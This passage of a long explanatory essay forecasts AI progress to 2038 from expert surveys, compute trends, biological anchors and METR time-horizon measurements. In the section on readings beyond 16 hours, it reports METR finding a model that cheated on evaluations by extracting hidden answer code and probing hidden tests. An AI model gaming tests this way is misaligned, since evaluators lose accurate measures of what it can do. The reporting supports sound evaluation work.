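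An invented example shows how the total can be split. Two experts forecast the share of US electricity that AI will use in some future year. One expects 10% and the other 20%, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Averaging their distributions gives a central value of 15%. If variation means variance (the square of the standard deviation), the total is

5² + 5² = 50.

The first 25 is the average of the experts' own variances. The second comes from their disagreement, since each central forecast lies five points from 15%. Half of the variation is therefore each expert's own uncertainty and half is disagreement between them, close to LEAP's 49% and 51%. Two experts who both expected 15%, with a standard deviation of about seven points, would have the same total variance without disagreeing.

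The split between experts' disagreement and each expert's own doubt matters to anyone deciding what to do about the uncertainty. Experts might disagree less if they compared their evidence, but their own doubt may remain until events settle the matter. The exact percentages depend on assumptions, because three percentiles don't determine a whole distribution. Some of the disagreement may also come from people reading a question differently. In ESPAI some of it certainly does, since the range of opinion there includes the effects of wording.

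Murphy and colleagues report medians for most LEAP questions, but means for the one about slow, moderate and rapid progress, because the medians for three scenarios need not add up to 100%. If three experts split 100% across the scenarios as 60–30–10, 10–60–30 and 30–10–60, each scenario has a median of 30% and the medians add up to 90%.

### What a headline year leaves out

The statement "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" leaves out that the question was about tasks, that the date combines two groups whose answers were 17 years apart, and that a quarter of the researchers may think it far less likely than the average suggests. Adamczewski asks people who quote the survey to give at least two points on the curve. For the shortest summary, he suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That summary still omits the 20% chance that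 the milestone comes before 2048, which matters to a reader interested in 2038.

Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical, so if their wording makes the forecasts in every round too early or too late, that bias should largely cancel out in a comparison between rounds. From 2022 to 2023 the 50% date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, an even larger shift than the one for tasks. In 2023 AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but the newcomers gave similar answers. The half of respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 leaned later, but even they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

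Researchers' forecasts for specific abilities changed much less than their forecasts for machines that can do everything, which moved much earlier. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

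## How far can the growth of computing power be projected?

Survey answers change with the wording of the question, so some forecasters prefer to start from something they can count. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Forecasters extend that growth, look for anything that might stop it, and then estimate what a model with that much compute could do, which is the hardest step.

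### What the growth consists of

Training compute is the money spent on training multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The product of these rates, 5.2, is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the training run should give the same total for training compute. All the rates below are Epoch AI's, except those for algorithms.

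| Quantity | Growth per year | Range or other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 times (90% interval) |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 2.5 times (2025 estimate) |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.3 times (2025 estimate) |
| Length of a training run, since 2020 | 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times (90% interval) |
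| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times | About 6 times in 2023 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | Up to 60 times |

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a model that takes too long to train will be out of date when it is finished. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that training runs will reach that length around 2027 if the present trend continues. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, unless developers made up the difference, for example by using more chips.

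*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Published estimates of that gain range from about 3 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. Some measure the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Others measure the fall in the price of running a model that reaches a given score, which also depends on cheaper chips and on models that reason more briefly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) use falling prices of this kind and warn that many record scores were possible only with more expensive models.

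One example comes from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's small model o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (fragments of words) to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

The choice of estimate for algorithmic progress hardly matters for next year's models, but it makes effective compute almost useless for forecasting 2038. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold annual algorithmic gain makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, and a 60-fold gain makes it grow 300-fold. After twelve years, the two projections differ by a factor of about four quadrillion.

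### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, assumes that a trend will continue unless there is a clear reason why it shouldn't. Someone using this method in 2020 would have forecast the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. If training compute keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year, a training run in 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times what leading models used in 2025. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete that run.

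The projection could be met even if growth slowed somewhat. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁹ would take only a 200-fold increase, so growth of about 3 times a year would be enough. However, companies have published little about their largest runs since early 2025, so nobody outside them knows whether the trend has held.

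The most uncertain limit is money. The hardware for a training run in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI companies' revenue would also reach hundreds of billions if it kept tripling, and Epoch AI estimates that doubling output in a tenth of the tasks people can do remotely would add 1–2% to GDP. Spending has since kept up with the projection. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. This investment takes up most of the operating profits of the large technology companies that pay for it, so further increases will be harder for them.

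The largest run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts of power, which only the biggest power stations can produce. Companies could spread the run over several sites, or build their own gas plants or solar farms with batteries. The trend is on course so far. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 946 megawatts in September 2026, and doubling that every year gives 10 gigawatts early in 2030. All AI data centres would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by then, or 2.4% if their consumption also doubled every year.

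**Chips** set a firmer limit, though a later one. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips. If the compute for a run grows fivefold each year while the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and a single run would need every AI chip in the world by early 2031. Training also competes with customers for chips. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon, especially for agents working on long tasks.

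Developers could also run out of **data**. Leading models' training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, and on that trend they will use up all public human-written text before 2030, perhaps before 2027. Epoch AI expects images, video and AI-written text to fill the gap. To train its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of problems whose solutions could be checked, and had the model generate trillions more tokens in attempts to solve them. But it is unclear how much models can learn from such data. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that this training mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

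*AI in 2030* finds no single obstacle that looks likely to stop the trends before 2030. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also published by Epoch AI, is more pessimistic. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and an advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute therefore adds about a year between planning and results, and investors will want to see those results before paying for the next increase. On this argument, the first trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

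At least one site is being built faster than that article assumed. The article expected Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. But one site is not enough to show that building is faster in general, and the longest delays, those for chip factories, apply only to much larger investments.

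Even a correct projection of compute is little help in predicting when AI will reach human level, and Epoch AI doesn't claim otherwise. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, differences in training compute account for less than half of the variation between models' scores. Epoch AI forecasts progress only on tasks where models are already improving. For example, it expects AI to write complex scientific software from a plain description by 2030. The forecast also left out too much. It cited proving a substantial new theorem unaided as something that more compute had barely improved, but a year later OpenAI's agents had apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

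### Carrying the trends to 2038

Growth of 5 times a year for twelve years multiplies training compute by about 240 million. The 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 4 to 6 times a year, which gives a factor between 17 million and 2.2 billion. The trends behind these numbers run into limits well before 2038, so there is no need to choose between them.

The supply of chips is the first problem, since one training run would use all of them by 2031. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, so its growth would slow unless the stock started to grow much faster. According to Epoch AI, once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, even fourfold growth would require investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If investment only doubled each year, it would still reach $16 trillion in 2031 and $128 trillion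 in 2034, which is more than the world now produces in a year.

Power holds out longer. If the demand of the largest site doubles every year from 946 megawatts, then by September 2038 it reaches

946 MW × 2¹² = 3.9 terawatts.

According to Epoch AI's report, the world uses about 23,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 2.6 terawatts. If ordinary demand keeps growing by 2.7% a year, it will average about 3.7 terawatts in 2038, which is less than a single data centre would need by then.

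So growth has to slow, and the projection depends on when. Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until the end of some year, and spending on training then grows only as fast as the economy, at an assumed 3% a year. Chips still improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, so compute then grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53 a year.

| Last year of fivefold growth | Training compute at the end of 2038, compared with the end of 2026 |
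|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,800 times |
| 2030 | 19,000 times |
| 2032 | 200,000 times |
| No slowdown | 240 million times |

If compute stops growing fivefold a year in 2030, then in 2038 it would be 19,000 times its 2026 level, but less than a ten-thousandth of what the unbroken trend would give. The increase by 2030 would be 625-fold. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months at present and would take more than five years after 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar change, with growth three to four times slower after 2027–2029, so that progress that took six years would take 20 to 25.

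Real spending would probably slow over several years, and could fall if investors lost confidence. The figures also depend on how quickly chips improve. With the older estimate of 1.3 times a year after 2030, the figure of 19,000 drops to about 6,500.

### From computing power to a date

To get a date from a compute projection, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute human-level AI requires. In 2020, six years before the time-horizon forecast described earlier, Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate this. She was forecasting *transformative AI*, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called her method *biological anchors* because she estimated the compute requirement by comparison with living things.

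She began with the brain, which she guessed does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The next step was to estimate how much compute it would take to train a network of similar power. If the network learned as efficiently as a child, it would need about 30 years' worth of brain activity, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training would need about 10⁴¹ FLOP if it had to repeat the whole of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data artificial networks need as they get larger. She then lowered the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and projected how much compute the largest developer could afford. The probability for any year was the share of her estimates that would be affordable by then.

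Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the result was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. A straight line between the first two gives 23% for 2038. Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about early dates, because datasets and testing could cause delays even when the compute was affordable, and too pessimistic about distant ones, because someone might have found a cheaper route by then. Her median was 2050, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040, which puts the probability for 2038 not far below half.

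Cotra's model produces very different dates with other people's inputs. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters forecast some of the quantities in the model. Replacing her forecasts with theirs, while keeping the same compute requirement, moves the median to about 2080 and lowers the probability for 2038 to roughly 10%. Hadshar cautions that this result isn't what the superforecasters themselves believed about AI.

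The main objection is that nobody knows how much compute transformative AI would require. Cotra's anchors for that amount span 17 orders of magnitude, and experience has ruled out very little of that range. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the compute of the lowest, the childhood anchor, without transforming the economy, so that estimate was too low. The highest, the evolution anchor, would remain out of reach in 2038 even if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

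This ignorance matters more when growth is slower. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a requirement that turns out to be a thousand times higher than expected delays AI by about two and a half years. On the slower path, with algorithms still improving threefold a year, the delay is four and a half years. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore predict a later date and be less sure of it.

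Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and with relying on scale when many of her critics didn't, but says her date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Many people in the field would agree, but the LEAP experts might not, since their answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057 once the condition about 2100 is removed.

### Ord's case for a slowdown, and the replies

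Toby Ord of the University of Oxford doubts that extra compute will keep producing as much progress, even if companies can buy it. He sees a different problem with each of the three ways they can use it, which are *pretraining* (teaching a model to predict text), reinforcement learning, and *inference* (running the finished model and letting it reason for longer).

In pretraining, halving the error in predicting text takes about 20 doublings of compute, a millionfold increase. At that rate, the 240-million-fold increase of the unbroken trend would cut the error by only about 60%, and the 19,000-fold increase by about 40%. Scaling has still been worthwhile because small reductions in this error have come with large gains in ability, but good text is also running out.

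Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI released with its first reasoning models. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had started with so little. When reinforcement learning is a tiny part of the training cost, a tenfold increase might raise the total by only a tenth. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

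The remaining way to use more compute is inference, where the company pays for the extra reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord wrote in February 2026 that he expected compute's contribution to AI progress to roughly halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He acknowledged that a new way of using compute could restore it.

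Epoch AI replies that inference costs are mainly a burden for the newest abilities. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later. This may overstate the savings, because small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Epoch AI also finds the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and a better training method has since more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. Ord did find one version of the chart with relative amounts of compute marked on it, which partly addresses the complaint.

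Costs also rise because models now take on bigger jobs. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. The important figure is the model's cost relative to a person's. A later Redwood Research analysis puts this at roughly 3% for tasks that a model completes half the time, and finds that the share hasn't risen as models have improved. This is a strong argument against the claim that inference is becoming unaffordable, at least for the well-specified tasks in METR's tests. It doesn't show that the next gains from training will cost as little as earlier ones did.

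For 2038, much depends on whether algorithms keep improving after growth in compute slows. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes they will. Even if AI's share of the economy stops rising, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.4-fold gain from chips would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, or by about 100,000 between 2030 and 2038. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Epoch AI expects them to find fewer improvements if they have to run fewer or smaller experiments. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, effective compute would grow less than 400-fold over those eight years, unless AI systems took over enough of the research to make up for the slowdown.

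## How far can trends in AI performance be projected?

A projection of computing power does not show what a model trained with it could do, so some forecasters project trends in measured performance directly. Their data follow three kinds of curve. A benchmark score rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens as it nears 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no ceiling and has lately risen by about the same number of points each year. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, keeps doubling.

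### Scores that flatten near 100%

Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in one year. A forecaster who adds two points a year expects 20% eight years later, while one who doubles the score every year gets an impossible 128% after five. The usual solution is to convert each score into *log-odds*,

ln [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of tasks solved, and to fit a straight line to the results. Odds of 4 to 96 are 2.04 times odds of 2 to 98, so on a steady trend the odds grow 2.04-fold every year. For a model at 10%, with odds of 1 to 9, the next step is

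1/9 × 2.04 = 0.227, and 0.227 ÷ 1.227 = 18%.

Going from 2% to 4% is therefore about the same step as going from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%.

| Years after the 4% score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points a year | 8% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Doubling every year | 16% | 64% | 128% | – | – |
| Straight line in log-odds | 15% | 42% | 60% | 75% | 93% |

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, says some of his forecasts were too slow partly because he hadn't fully appreciated how much progress a rise from 2% to 4% represents. He equates it with a rise from 10% to 20%, which is roughly right for low scores.

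A trend can be projected only after scores have started to change. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a forecaster in 2013, who could have extended the trend in speech recognition by two years but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A larger problem for 2038 is that the fitted curve for almost any benchmark that models have begun to solve will be close to its ceiling by then.

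### An index without a ceiling

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on each one depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

ln [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *a* × (ability − difficulty),

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. When an easy test is no longer informative, harder ones extend the scale, provided that enough models have taken both.

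Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists recent scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI puts recent growth at the frontier at 14 to 15 points a year, so the two points between Astra and Fable equal less than two months of progress. Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress.

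At that rate the index would reach about 340 to 350 by the end of 2038. That score means little by itself, but forecasters can convert the points into a more familiar measure. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. Growth of 15 points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months. This agrees with recent estimates from METR's tests, but it is not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

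### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

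An AI agent then attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

ln [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *b* × log₂(*H* ÷ *h*),

where *h* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *h* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

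The horizon describes how hard a task is, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent gets every two-hour task right half the time. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR wants tasks that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new fault.

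Timothy B. Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months.

### From 16 hours to a working year

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*),

where *H*₀ is the starting value and *D* is the doubling time in months. METR's reading of May 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. A working year has about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, and a 125-fold increase takes 6.97 doublings. At the recent pace of about four months per doubling, the horizon reaches a working year after 28 months, in September 2028. At the older pace of about seven months, it takes 49 months, until June 2030.

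The arithmetic continues easily beyond that point, but the measure does not. A forty-year career has 80,000 working hours, and the horizon passes that in June 2030 on the faster trend and July 2033 on the slower one. By the end of 2038, 151 months after the starting point, even the slower trend gives

16 × 2^(151/7) ≈ 50 million hours,

or about 25,000 working years. On the faster trend it is nearly two billion. No person could attempt such a task, so METR could not time one. A project that really took 25,000 working years would involve thousands of people, and its difficulty would lie largely in dividing up the work, which METR's tasks deliberately exclude. The most that the projection can say about 2038 is that length will no longer be what stops AI from completing this kind of task.

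### The choice of starting year

The doubling time depends heavily on which models a forecaster includes. In January, METR (2026) published a table with three values, based on an enlarged set of tasks. The last two columns project forward from 16 hours in May 2026 using each value.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year (arithmetic) | Working year reached (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
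| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | November 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2028 |

A later starting year leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusually good release has more influence on the slope. An earlier starting year includes GPT-2 and other systems built very differently from today's agents. The estimates also change quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the long run.

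Todd had to make the same choice in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the two trends, and progress continued at the faster rate. That outcome doesn't show which trend to use for the next twelve years. If the extra speed came from expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, as Ord's argument implies, companies can't repeat that expansion, and the longer-term trend is the better guide.

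An error in the slope matters much more than an error in the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from very few attempts and failed attempts are excluded. Including the failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which sets the slope, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

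A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts every date by only five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

### Readings beyond 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. The best models now solve nearly everything in the suite, so they fail too few tasks to show where their success rate drops to half. If an agent solves most of the 16-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer, the data would look much the same whether its true horizon was 30 hours or 300. Cotra adds that METR has few very long tasks and more often has to estimate how long people would need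 for them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the newest measurements even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it included code in its trial submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but counting them as failures could penalise it on tasks it might have solved honestly.

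METR's latest update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For very long tasks, METR has to rely on estimates of how long people would take, since it can hardly pay people to spend a year on each of dozens of tasks. Longer tasks can therefore extend the chart by only a few doublings, which isn't enough to reach 2038.

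### Tidy tests and untidy work

Most real work doesn't look like METR's tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes through differences that METR itself lists. A program scores the results, so the tasks have to be fairly closed and need little judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also considers the sample of people too small and too closely connected to METR, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

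METR accepts much of this. The people it timed came to each task without context, like a new employee, so someone familiar with the project could often finish sooner. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. ErnestScribbler's analysis partly addresses the complaint about the sample by showing that plausible errors in the human times hardly change the trend.

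Using data from inside AI companies, Naam finds that Google's model completes real research tasks with 80% success only when they are up to about nine minutes long, and OpenAI's up to 16 minutes, after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from ECI scores would be 41 times as long for Google's model and 33 times as long for OpenAI's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months on the faster trend. That delay would matter little for 2038 if AI improved as quickly at real work as it does on the tests. Naam's more important claim is that it improves more slowly at real work. He argues that the horizon at OpenAI, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than the test-based extrapolations predicted.

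OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. Besides the rise on two-to-four-hour tasks described earlier, from 23% to 46% between March and October, success on four-to-eight-hour tasks went from 13% to 35%. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, one can draw METR's kind of curve through each month's pair of figures:

| OpenAI's research tasks (arithmetic) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
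|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the result suggests how both sides could be right. On real research tasks, agents seem to be learning to do longer work about as quickly as METR's trend implies, without becoming much more dependable at short work. The type of task also matters. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

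Epoch AI argues more generally that benchmarks are useful despite such problems. Developers have always tuned their models to popular tests to some extent, which inflates the scores, but in the past, real abilities improved as scores rose. A projection based on benchmarks can therefore overestimate the speed of progress and still be right about its direction.

### Half the time is not reliable

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a chart of the tasks AI models complete 50% of the time doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. An employer could hardly use an accountant who got half of all tax returns wrong. He adds that METR's tasks would still be hard for the models if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

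If a program can check the result, a low success rate is less of a problem because the agent can try again. But retrying helps only with tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds. GPT-5 sometimes succeeded on a third of the tasks and always failed on another third.

METR's May estimates put the horizon at about 3.1 hours for 80% success and 16 hours for 50%, which makes *b* in the fitted curve about 0.59. The curve then implies a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, as the 50% and 80% horizons have on its own tests. If they do, the 99% horizon, which is nearly eight doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, would reach any given length 31 months later on the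 faster trend and 55 months later on the slower. The estimate for OpenAI's real tasks is a reason to doubt that the horizons will keep growing at similar rates.

### A good fit can belong to the wrong curve

Even perfect measurements up to today would leave several futures possible. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and is now doubling every four months. Each doubling might continue to take four months, or each might take 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

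| Each doubling takes | Horizon in January 2027 | Working year reached | End of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 60 hours | July 2029 | About 700 working years |
| The same time | 64 hours | September 2028 | 1.8 billion working years |
| 10% less than the last | 69 hours | February 2028 | No value: infinite from September 2029 |

METR couldn't distinguish a time horizon of 60 hours from one of 69 hours next January, so its data would fit all three curves. Yet one of those curves reaches infinity nine years before the end of 2038.

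titotal raised this problem with the models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its forecasters gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even without any help from AI in research. They reasoned that the step from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than the step from one day to ten, since a system that can manage a century of work must already have most of the skills it needs. titotal replied that hardly any data supported this and that the formula they had chosen for the acceleration was arbitrary.

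The forecasters agreed that the formula was fairly arbitrary. They corrected several mistakes, dropped one of their arguments and paid titotal $500. But they defended using judgement, arguing that a model restricted to what the data can establish would leave out important factors. For example, a curve fitted only to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, could level off at 0.5 even though known solutions already scored 1.0, so they set the ceiling themselves. They also said that without the disputed assumption, AI was significantly less likely to outperform the best human programmers by the end of 2027, though the probability was still above 10%.

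*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* compared METR's plain exponential with a straight line and with a curve that accelerates towards infinity. The exponential fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR rejects a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowing yet, though it admits that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Tiny differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but progress could still level off before 2038.

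### How the objections change the date

The next table turns these objections into delays by showing when the horizon reaches a working year under different assumptions. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so two rows cover work where the horizon is a thousand times shorter than in METR's software tests. The last column assumes that the doubling time becomes 3.5 times as long after 2030, in line with the slower growth in computing power that some forecasters expect.

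| Horizon of one working year (arithmetic) | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Every 7 months, then 3.5 times slower after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests, 50% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Software tests, 99% success | 2031 | About the start of 2035 | 2045 |
| Work with a horizon 1,000 times shorter, 50% success | About the end of 2031 | 2036 | 2049 |
| The same work, 99% success | 2034 | 2040 | 2065 |

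Someone who doubts that METR's tests resemble real work can therefore still expect AI to do year-long tasks in most fields by 2038, as long as the trend continues. Someone who accepts the tests but expects progress to slow after 2030 should expect this only for tasks where it is acceptable for half the attempts to fail. The slowdown makes the largest difference, and nobody can tell from METR's data whether it will happen. None of these dates account for the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which would bring them forward.

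## What if AI speeds up AI research?

Most of the growth in computing power and test scores happened when people did nearly all AI research themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code and documents from 2021 to 2023, copied short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then began letting agents write and edit whole files. Each model now helps to build the next. If that help makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model can do more of the work, the one after it may arrive even sooner.

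But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers have said that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. Better robots can reach higher branches, but progress keeps accelerating only if they improve faster than the remaining fruit gets harder to reach.

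### The condition for continued acceleration

A simple formula describes this race. The efficiency of AI software is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. The *returns to research effort*, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI already does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one, which is twice as much if *r* is 1. With twice the workforce, it therefore takes

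2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long. If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the one before. If *r* is below 1, efficiency still improves, but ever more slowly. The table starts with a doubling that takes all of 2027.

| Months taken by each doubling (arithmetic) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
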